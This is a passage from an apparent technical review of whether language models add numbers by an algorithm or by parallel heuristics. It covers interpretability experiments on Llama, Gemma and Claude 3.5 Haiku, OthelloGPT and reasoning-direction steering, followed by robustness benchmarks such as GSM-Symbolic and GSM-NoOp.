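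On 200 pairs of additions, the units swap produced the predicted answer 51 per cent of the time, the tens swap 33 per cent and the hundreds swap 68.5 per cent. In Llama3-70B the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. Each rate comes from the selection threshold that worked best for that group, so the rates are probably somewhat too high.

The swap does more than exchange a digit. In Llama3-8B, the units swap lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points and raised that of the predicted answer by 31. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 18 points, and the remaining 30 went to outputs that no mixture of those digits produces. The swap may have these other effects because the groups of neurons are so large. On average they contain about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5 per cent to preserve most of the circuit's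 score.

The most informative experiment in the paper involves a carry. The base prompt is again 347 + 231 = 578, and the source is 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The swap should change the answer to 582, as in 347 + 235, if the units group handles the whole units column, including the carry, and to 572 if it only sets the units digit. Over 200 such pairs, answers without the carry, like 572, gained the most probability.

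So the units group does not send a carry to the tens. For this pair, the result also counts against the idea that the model picks the number ending in 2 nearest to its estimate of the sum, because 582 is nearer to 578 than 572 is. The result fits column addition only if other components work out the carry directly from the operands. The researchers selected neurons using sums without carries, so they were unlikely to find such components.

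Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it is about to write the hundreds digit, it also has a group for the tens, which is sizeable only in layers 28 to 31. The researchers suggest that this smaller group determines whether a carry will reach the hundreds.

Looking one digit ahead is not always enough to predict a carry. In 347 + 258, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit is 5 or 6 depending on the units. A model that looked only at the tens would often get such sums wrong, and Bie and colleagues found that leading models of 2025 make mistakes on these same carries.

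### Two paths through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a commercial model in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs. This network has many units, called features, most of which are inactive at any given time. Many features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how the active features contribute to one another and to the answer.

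For "36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. On the path for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum's size at different levels of precision. On one, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" leads to "the sum is about 92". The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

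The feature for 6 + 9 acts like an entry in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why something like it has to exist. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so the contributions of the two operands simply add up: $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature fires whenever $f$, a sum of one term from each operand, exceeds some threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the operands, and the network needs at least one intermediate step. The same constraint applies to the simple neurons of GPT-J. A gated neuron like those in Llama 3 can avoid it because it multiplies two such sums.

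Interventions in the real model mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed largely intact, and the model answered 98, which combines the original tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas the same reasoning would give 92, from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

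Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the 6 + 9 feature was also active in text that wasn't a plain sum. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

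The model can also use a result without writing it down. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", it activates features for 4 + 5 that by default make 9 a more likely output. But other features detect the multiplication, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found 95, it described carrying, but no carrying appears in the graph. They also traced the answer in that longer conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to describe addition from explanations people have written, while training separately shaped how it adds. The description was partly true, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9, but anyone who took it as evidence would have wrongly concluded that the model used column addition.

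### What the attribution graph leaves out

The graph does not explain why attention brings the operands to the equals sign, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, both when drawing the graph and during the interventions. For the same reason, the graph can't show how the model recognises that a citation or a table requires addition.

The imitation network also differs from the model it imitates. The largest imitation of a smaller Anthropic model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two agree exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. They also group and label the features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases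 are successes.

The most important open question about addition is how accurate the size paths are. Combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is nearly always within 5 of the sum, and an estimate that good already contains the information a carry would supply. The graph shows features for "about 92" but does not show what keeps such estimates close enough to the sum across all pairs of operands.

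### A bag of heuristics or an approximate algorithm?

All of these studies found units that respond to ranges or remainders and that together select the answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe their result as parallel heuristics and say it broadly agrees with that of Nikankin and colleagues, but Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a similar result as an algorithm.

Both an algorithm and a bag of heuristics can work by summing many small contributions. In Nanda and colleagues' small network, five frequencies each favour many answers and their total picks out the right one, yet few would call that a bag of heuristics, because every contribution depends on the same quantity, $a + b$, through a formula that holds for all inputs. In a bag of heuristics, each rule would get its information from the operands in its own way, and a rule that works for one region of the problem would not cover the next.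 Resolving the dispute therefore depends on finding out what happens before the final neurons respond.

Nikankin and colleagues have a good case that models use a bag of heuristics. They accept the Fourier features but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism, because the four operations together involve many other features and rules. They found a neuron that responds selectively to results from 150 to 180, whereas a neuron that read only the circle with period 100 would also respond to results around 65 and 265. The helix also accounts for multiplication and division less well than for addition. GPT-J gets one in five two-digit sums wrong, which an algorithm for addition should not do. Even Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one method among several, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Finally, if any collection of rules that usually gives the right answer counts as an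 approximate algorithm, the term no longer excludes anything.

Some evidence suggests instead that the rules are parts of an algorithm. The same few periods appear in the number vectors, in the inputs of neurons and in the final scores, which would be unlikely if the rules were unrelated. If a neuron read a representation of numbers on a circle with period 10, we would expect it to fit a label such as "the result ends in 5". GPT-J appears to build a representation of the sum in one set of layers and read it in the next, and Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from digits to table entries to properties of the sum. Rules that act "in no order" would not produce these sequences. GPT-J's errors don't settle the question, because a sound procedure with a noisy last step would make the same ones.

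For two-digit addition in GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku, "approximate algorithm" seems the better description, mainly because the steps happen in order. The case is weaker for Llama3-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found periodic addition neurons in its close relative, but the digit swaps often fail, and the helix for the sum has less effect there. For multiplication and division, none of these studies has identified a shared intermediate value, so the bag of heuristics remains the best available account.

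### Experiments that would separate them

Patching in a helix for $a + b$ at the last token is not a strong test of an algorithm, because it amounts to handing the model the answer. It would be more telling to change part of one operand. Take 36 + 59, and at the token 59 replace the positions on the three small circles with those of 72, leaving the large circle and the straight part alone. The operand now has the size of 59 but the last digit of 72. The possible methods then give different answers:

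| If the model | It should answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the small circles | 95 |
| Adds in columns, with 5 as the tens digit and 2 as the units digit | 88 |
| Combines an estimate of about 95 with the last digit of 6 + 2 | 98 |
| Takes the whole number 72 from the swap | 108 |

If a model adds with a particular algorithm, its answers should match that algorithm's predictions for nearly every pair of operands. A model that uses a bag of rules learned from ordinary numbers should respond less regularly to an operand that doesn't correspond to any ordinary number. The swap in the *Polymer* citation gave the predictable result expected of an algorithm, but it was a single case, and column addition would also have led to 1998.

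Researchers could also test the order of the steps. If the late neurons of GPT-J all depend on the helix for $a + b$, removing that helix after layer 18 should stop both the range neurons and the remainder neurons from responding. If each neuron has its own source of information about the operands, many should still respond. The experiment would need a control that removes equally large but unrelated parts of the vector.

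Fine-tuning makes it possible to study transfer to new operands, which is harder in a model trained on much of the internet. Zhou and colleagues chose their test sums at random, so the training set contained close neighbours of most of them. For example, GPT-2-XL's training set may not have included 15 + 93, but it probably included 15 + 92 or 16 + 93. Rules with imprecise boundaries could cover such small gaps. A stricter design would withhold a whole block of sums from training, such as all those in which both numbers lie between 100 and 150, while keeping those numbers in other sums. A method that builds the sum from a general representation of each number should still work inside the block. Rules tied to regions of operand pairs should fail there, and do worse towards the middle than near the edges.

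## Whether the finding holds outside arithmetic

Addition may be an unusual task for a language model, because it requires an exact number and most ordinary text contains little addition. Evidence about other tasks comes from a small transformer that plays a board game, a direction in the activations that seems to separate reasoning from recall, and the weights a model uses to recite memorised passages.

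### Legal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of opposing discs leads from the empty square to one of the player's own discs. Those opposing discs then become the player's.

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves so far, yet it predicts legal moves with over 99 per cent accuracy. It can't have memorised the answers, because a random game soon reaches a sequence of moves that none of the training games contained.

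*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work that found two steps in how the model predicts legal moves. The model first computes which squares are empty, which belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent. A linear probe can read this board state from the activations after the early layers with over 99 per cent accuracy. The model then predicts legal moves from the board state. When researchers edited the internal board state, the predictions changed to match, so the model does use it as an intermediate value. Nobody has shown this for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B.

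*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines how the model carries out both steps. For the first, it describes a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and a disc has just landed on A4. The neuron doesn't apply this rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also fires on some boards where B4 or C4 should stay the player's own, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons respond to the number of moves played, whatever the moves were. This helps because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, but an exact procedure wouldn't need the move count.

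The second step is easier to check, because one can list every line that makes a move legal. From a corner, for example, there are three directions, each with one to six opposing discs, which gives 18 patterns. The study counts 1,036 patterns, but 76 of these belong to the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start. The 60 squares on which a move is possible have the other 960. In layers 4 to 6, single neurons detected 75 per cent of the 1,036 patterns almost without error.

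Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average, which suggests that several neurons support each move. In the last layer, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability by 15 per cent. Neurons that respond to the same pattern can have opposite effects, and labelling neurons by activation alone would not show this difference.

Singh and colleagues tested the rules more strictly. They trained small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons, fewer than half. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves well, but when they removed the neurons, its performance dropped sharply. This replacement test gives much better evidence than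 finding a label that fits a neuron.

They also removed the neurons for one pattern and compared boards where that pattern made a square legal with boards where a different pattern made the same square legal. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points on the first kind of board and 3.1 on the second. This comparison keeps the output constant, which the removal tests on arithmetic did not. For subtraction, a researcher could remove the neurons for "the second number ends in 8" and compare 226 − 68 with 200 − 42, since both equal 158.

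### Why rules can be enough for Othello

A bag of rules can solve the second step exactly, because there are only 960 patterns and a single match makes a move legal. A model that detects them all doesn't have to weigh them against one another. Sums have no such finite list, and changing one digit in a sum can change every digit of the answer. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000.

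The first step is more like addition, since an early capture can affect who owns a disc many moves later. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that the obvious procedure would update the board up to 60 times in sequence, and the model has only eight layers. Rules that are usually right, with later rules to correct them, may be close to the best that a network with so few layers can do. They are good enough that the model's top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 cases.

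Another commenter questions whether many local rules amount to a bag of heuristics. A computer program that checks every line from every square is clearly an algorithm, but if it ran all the checks at once, each would look like an isolated rule. The commenter proposes asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. In the second step, the definition of a legal move generates all 960 patterns, and the model detects most of them, so this step is close to an algorithm carried out in parallel. The error-prone rule for A4 doesn't follow from any such description, so "bag of heuristics" fits the first step better. The label may be incomplete even there, since Singh and colleagues cite work that found circuits for carrying changes of ownership from move to move.

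### A direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They collected a set $D_R$ of questions that need reasoning and a set $D_M$ of questions that need recall. They recorded the residual stream $h(x)$ at the last token of each question $x$ and subtracted one average from the other:

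$$r = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x\in D_R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x\in D_M} h(x)$$

They call $r$ a linear reasoning feature, or LiReF, and compute one for each layer. The reasoning set included GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and the recall set included questions about facts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to divide MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, between the two sets.

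The researchers added $\alpha r$ to the activations, using a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the feature and a negative $\alpha$ to weaken it. They also defined a complete removal, which subtracts the activations' component along $r$, but all their reported results come from adding $\alpha r$. Strengthening the feature raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0 to 53.1 per cent, and weakening it raised accuracy on the factual benchmark PopQA from 33.4 to 35.6 per cent.

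Averaged over the four models, however, the gains vary more with the benchmark than with the type of question. Scores on both halves of MMLU-Pro rose by nearly 8 points, although the researchers intervened in opposite directions on the two halves, while scores on the other four benchmarks rose by between 1 and 3. Perhaps the intervention mainly helped the models handle MMLU-Pro's ten-option format.

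The result most relevant to memorisation comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of new instances of GSM8K questions. Weakening the feature reduced accuracy more on the new instances than on the originals, and weakening it slightly improved accuracy a little on the originals. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the originals. But the new instances might be more sensitive to any disturbance, and Hong and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

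Format can't fully explain the direction, because both halves of MMLU-Pro have the same format. Topic is harder to rule out, because GPT-4o's instructions made it part of the label. The researchers told GPT-4o to add 0.5 to a question's score if it contained numbers and 0.3 for each calculation, and they counted scores above 0.5 as reasoning. A legal question in the instructions, described there as needing several steps of reasoning, gets only 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities. In LLaMA3-8B, the scores correlated strongly (0.84) with position along the direction, but numbers in the questions might explain much of that correlation. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions.

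A better test would use questions that match in topic, wording and numbers. "Water boils at 100 °C. What is that in Fahrenheit?" has a famous answer, 212. "A liquid boils at 85 °C. What is that in Fahrenheit?" probably requires a calculation. If the direction reflects the method, the two questions should lie far apart along it.

Research from 2026 gives further reason for caution, although none of it retests the LiReFs. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that perfectly distinguished three kinds of reasoning, each drawn from a different benchmark. Its accuracy dropped to chance when they removed information about the benchmark from the activations. This was bound to happen, because doing so also removed the information about the kind of reasoning. In their more informative steering test, five of 20 random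 directions worked at least as well as the direction between two kinds of reasoning (p = 0.286).

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 248 candidate "reasoning features" and judged none of them genuine. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more favourable evidence, describing a feature that responds to many different requests to reason but hardly at all to a request to restate the problem step by step. However, stronger activation did not reliably lead to better answers.

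Even a genuine LiReF would not show whether a model solves a problem with a bag of heuristics or an algorithm, though it might show when the model starts to work on it. Recalling a capital city also differs from recalling a memorised answer to a problem that calls for calculation.

### Removing the weights that recite text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) changed a model's weights instead of its activations. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss has high curvature in a direction if it rises steeply when the weights move that way.

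A memorised passage usually depends on a few directions with high curvature, but these differ from passage to passage. Averaged over many texts, they therefore look flat. Directions that the model uses for many texts keep their curvature in the average. Removing the flattest directions should thus damage recitation more than general abilities. The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each MLP weight matrix $W$, record the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss at the matrix's output.
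2. Compute the averages $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
3. Write the matrix as a sum of components, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$. The estimated curvature of each component is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

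If both sets of eigenvalues were 4 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 16, 4, 4 and 1. The first would account for 64 per cent of the total, so a threshold of 60 per cent would remove the other three. Merullo and colleagues used this threshold on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns to suppress a given set of memorised passages.

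| Accuracy on | Original model | Flat directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with the source supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
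| Computer science questions | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

Editing the model impaired its arithmetic far more than its logic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, including 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

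The gain on Boolean expressions is less impressive than it looks. In the example that Merullo and colleagues present as improved reasoning, the edited model groups "False or not True and False" wrongly and evaluates "False or not True" as true. It reaches the right answer only because anything combined with "and False" is false.

BalancedSubnet also stopped the model from reciting nearly all the training passages, yet multi-step arithmetic fell by only 2 points (last column). This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that the model had memorised its sums. Arithmetic depends on weights that the curvature method removes along with the recited passages, not on reciting text in general.

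Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that those weights could hold memorised sums, narrow heuristics or a precise algorithm. The method estimates curvature from ordinary training text, and if few passages require exact addition, even a perfect adding circuit would look flat. If the measurement were repeated on text full of varied sums, directions used for many sums should gain curvature, while directions used for only one memorised sum should stay flat. This would distinguish a shared mechanism from memorised answers, but it would not show whether that mechanism is an algorithm or a set of widely used heuristics.

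Breaking down the arithmetic results by how common the operands are would also help. For facts, the edit barely affected the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on rare ones, such as a company's chief executive, fell by up to 78 per cent. If accuracy also fell most on sums with rare operands, memorisation or narrow rules would become more likely explanations. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation of curvature to edit models without damaging their other abilities, but it does not replicate the arithmetic result.

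### General procedures in language tasks

These studies are not evidence that language models use a "bag of heuristics" for everything they do. OthelloGPT shows that networks can rely on local rules outside arithmetic, but it is a small model trained on one game. The curvature results suggest that arithmetic and logic depend on different parts of the same language model, so a finding about sums may not apply to logic puzzles.

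Interventions have also confirmed intermediate values in language tasks. Examples are Anthropic's swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the singular-or-plural variable that Sutter and colleagues examined. The procedures in both tasks are very short. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found a longer one in the chess engine Leela, whose network represents its best future moves and relies on them in certain positions. This is evidence that the network looks ahead, which a collection of rules about the current position would not do, but Leela is not a language model.

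Nested sentences such as "the dog the cat chased ran away" would be a good test of whether the finding holds for language. A general procedure would match each noun to its verb by the structure of the sentence, however odd the meaning. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that, at the third level of complexity, models that did not write out their reasoning correctly answered 84.1 per cent of easy questions about plausible sentences, but only 66.9 per cent of those about implausible ones. Medium questions showed no such gap. The study compares only answers, so it can't show whether the models match nouns to verbs internally. Researchers could test this with an interchange intervention, replacing the activations thought to encode the match in one sentence with those from another and checking whether the model then names the other animal.

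## Writing equivalent problems that isolate surface patterns

Interventions require access to a model's activations, and most explain a single token. Comparing accuracy on equivalent problems requires only the model's answers, so researchers can also test commercial models and problems that take several written steps. These problems are hard to write because each new version must differ from the original only in its surface. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy may be unrelated to surface patterns.

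### From one problem to many

In one question from the school benchmark GSM8K, Scotland has 220 castles, 40 per cent of them are ruins, and half of the ruins are unmanned. The task is to find the number of unmanned ruins, which is 44. A researcher can turn this question into many others in six steps:

1. Mark everything that may change. Here the country becomes a variable, 220 becomes $N$ and 40 becomes $p$, while the word "half" stays.
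2. Write the answer as a formula, in this case $Np/200$.
3. Give each variable a range around its original value. $N$ could be any multiple of 10 from 150 to 300, and $p$ any multiple of 10 from 10 to 90.
4. Add conditions that keep the question sensible. The number of unmanned ruins has to be whole, so $Np$ must be divisible by 200. This leaves 104 of the 144 combinations.
5. Draw values at random, fill in the template and calculate each answer from the formula.
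6. Check the template and a sample of the instances.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, describe several checks for the last step. They used software to confirm that none of the original values remained in the template, that those values met all the conditions and that they led to the original answer. They then read ten random instances of each template. After running all the models, they also reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This is an easy way to find wrong answer keys, but it misses an ambiguous question if at least two models happen to give the intended answer.

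The ranges for new numbers should also exclude impossible values, because a question can meet the conditions on divisibility and still be implausible. *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) quotes a GSM8K question about a 10-foot shark with two small fish attached to it, alongside a GSM-Symbolic version in which the shark has become a 60-foot dolphin, far longer than any real one. If a model does worse on such a question, the cause could be the odd content rather than the new numbers.

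Researchers can also ask a language model to write the new versions. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) reproduces one benchmark's instructions for this. The suggested changes are renaming variables, replacing a statement with its contrapositive, or turning a divisibility condition into one about remainders. The model must also justify each variant in one sentence. This check is weak because a model that changed the problem by mistake may well justify the mistake. Solving both versions independently would be safer.

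The result of interest is the variant effect, the change in accuracy from the original questions to the new instances. With $m$ templates and $k$ instances of each,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} o_i$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the model solves original question $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $x_{ij}$ is the same for instance $j$ of its template.

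### Which changes keep the problem the same

The table ranks five kinds of change, starting with the one that best preserves the problem.

| Change | The castle question afterwards | What stays the same | What may change by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Wales instead of Scotland | Steps, numbers and answer | How familiar the story is |
| Wording | "Nobody works at half of the ruins" | Steps, numbers and answer | The meaning |
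| Format | "Two hundred and twenty" instead of 220 | Steps, numbers and answer | The tokens, or whether the marking software finds the answer |
| Numbers | 260 castles and 70 per cent, so the answer is 91 | Steps | The difficulty of the arithmetic |
| Algebraic identity | $e^{\log 40}$ per cent instead of 40 | Numbers and answer | The number of steps and the knowledge required |

Even a variable's name can carry information, as when the letter $r$ suggests a radius in a geometry problem. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore renames the variables in advanced problems in several ways, from helpful names to names that give no hint. It separates these versions from a second group, which changes the numbers and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof.

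Changes in wording are harder to check, because no formula can confirm that two sentences mean the same thing. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites the content of questions while preserving the calculations and the answer, and people checked the published versions. The 14 models it tested did consistently worse on the rewritten questions, and worse still when the numbers also changed.

Format can affect how answers are scored as well as how the model performs. In one of Negi and colleagues' examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B correctly worked out an average age of 45 but did not present its final answer in the required way, so the software counted it as wrong. If a new version of a problem makes such slips more common, measured accuracy falls even though the model's mathematics is as good as before.

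Changing the numbers in a problem keeps the steps the same but changes the arithmetic within them. For example, 50 per cent of 220 can be found by halving, a shortcut that doesn't work for 40 per cent. It therefore helps to separate arithmetic errors from errors in setting up the steps, and Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) propose an automatic method for this in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*. A model that sets up every step correctly and then miscalculates has not been misled by the surface details of the story.

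Researchers have to change one aspect of a problem at a time to find out which change matters. *MathRobust-LV* (2025), a benchmark of changes in wording, criticises GSM-Symbolic for altering several aspects at once. GSM-Symbolic's main set does change names and numbers together, but Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested versions with only new names or only new numbers.

### What GSM-Symbolic found

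Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published their study in October 2024 and revised it in August 2025. They made templates from 100 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and generated 50 instances of each, which gave them 50 question sets with one instance of every template in each set. They tested 25 models, including four from OpenAI. The prompt contained eight worked examples from GSM8K and told the model to think step by step, so the results concern written-out solutions, not single forward passes.

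| Model | Accuracy on the 100 original questions | Average accuracy on the 50 new sets | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |

In 22 of the 25 rows of the full results, accuracy was higher on the original questions than on the new ones. Accuracy on the best and worst sets also differed by over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, although some variation is inevitable with only 100 questions per set.

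When only the names changed, the models' accuracy stayed close to that on the original questions. It fell further and varied more when the numbers changed, and most when both changed. If the models had simply recognised the wording of leaked questions, new names might have lowered their accuracy more. But a model could ignore the names and still rely on a remembered calculation with the original numbers.

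Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the questions had leaked into the training data. They also propose that the models imitate reasoning steps they have seen instead of reasoning formally, but the scores don't support a claim that general. GPT-4o's score barely fell. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

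Some of the published scores also appear to be wrong. For five pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version tuned to follow instructions, the results table gives both models the same average on the new questions and the same standard deviation:

| Pair | Base model, original questions | Tuned model, original questions | Both models, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2b | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.2% (± 2.21) |
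| Gemma 7b | 50.0% | 33.0% | 25.6% (± 3.25) |
| Gemma2 2b | 46.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% (± 3.04) |
| Gemma2 9b | 87.0% | 87.0% | 79.1% (± 2.99) |
| Llama3 8b | 61.0% | 74.0% | 74.6% (± 2.94) |

Two different models are very unlikely to agree this closely over 5,000 questions, let alone five pairs of models. Most likely, someone copied one model's results into the other's row. If the entries were correct, the base version of Llama3-8B would have gained 13.6 points on unfamiliar questions and the base version of Gemma-7b would have lost 24.4. The figures for Gemma2-9b-it may also belong to its base model. Using these rows reliably would require running the models again.

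### When an added clause changes the task

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. One of their templates asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the rate again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the answer becomes $24. The hardest version also takes 25 per cent off any bill above $10, so the answer becomes $18. These problems require different steps, so they are not equivalent to the original.

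| Model | One clause fewer | Standard | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The researchers argue that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps grows, and they take this as evidence against formal reasoning. If every clause added one step and a model was equally likely to make a mistake on each, accuracy would fall by the same proportion each time. Phi-3.5-mini instead keeps 94 per cent of its previous accuracy after the first added clause, 79 per cent after the next and 69 per cent after the last. But the clauses are not equally hard. The discount in the phone example applies only under a condition, so the model has to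 compare the bill with a threshold before calculating the final price. The researchers acknowledge that a clause need not add exactly one step. Also, o1-preview did no worse on the longest questions than on the shortest.

The last column comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of questions, each with an added clause meant to have no effect on the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

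We would expect this from a heuristic such as "subtract a smaller number that follows the word 'but'". Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models similarly tended to turn the word "discount" into a multiplication, whatever the context. Every model they tested did much worse on these questions. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65 points, to 18.0 per cent.

However, a reader may reasonably take some of these clauses as relevant. School problems seldom mention a number without a reason, so pupils also learn to use every number they see. The kiwi question is fairly clear, since small kiwis still count as kiwis, but another question is much less clear. Someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and two muffins. The expected answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini removed the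 donated items first and answered 63 − 24 = $39. The "if" supports this reading, because the condition would otherwise have no purpose.

An older test, GSM-IC, avoids most of this ambiguity. In an example that Negi and colleagues quote, a question about Mary's sweets also mentions how many books her mother owns. A cooperative reader would have no reason to add the books to the sweets, so a model that did so would clearly be making a mistake.

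In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by replacing the eight worked examples with other instances of the same question, without the irrelevant clause. Performance hardly changed for several models, though it improved considerably for some weaker ones. The researchers think these examples should have shown the models that the extra information was irrelevant. But examples without the clause can't show how to treat it, and a reader might conclude that the clause is there to change the answer.

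Their other experiment, which used examples from different GSM-NoOp questions whose solutions all correctly ignored an irrelevant clause, is more convincing. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so misunderstanding the question probably doesn't explain all the errors these two small models made. To test the objection in stronger models, researchers could ask people to solve the same questions and keep only those that nearly everyone reads as intended. They could also add a sentence such as "count kiwis of every size". A model that still subtracted five would be failing to follow an explicit instruction.

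In either case, GSM-NoOp tests whether a model can select the relevant information, not how it calculates.

### Keeping the answer fixed

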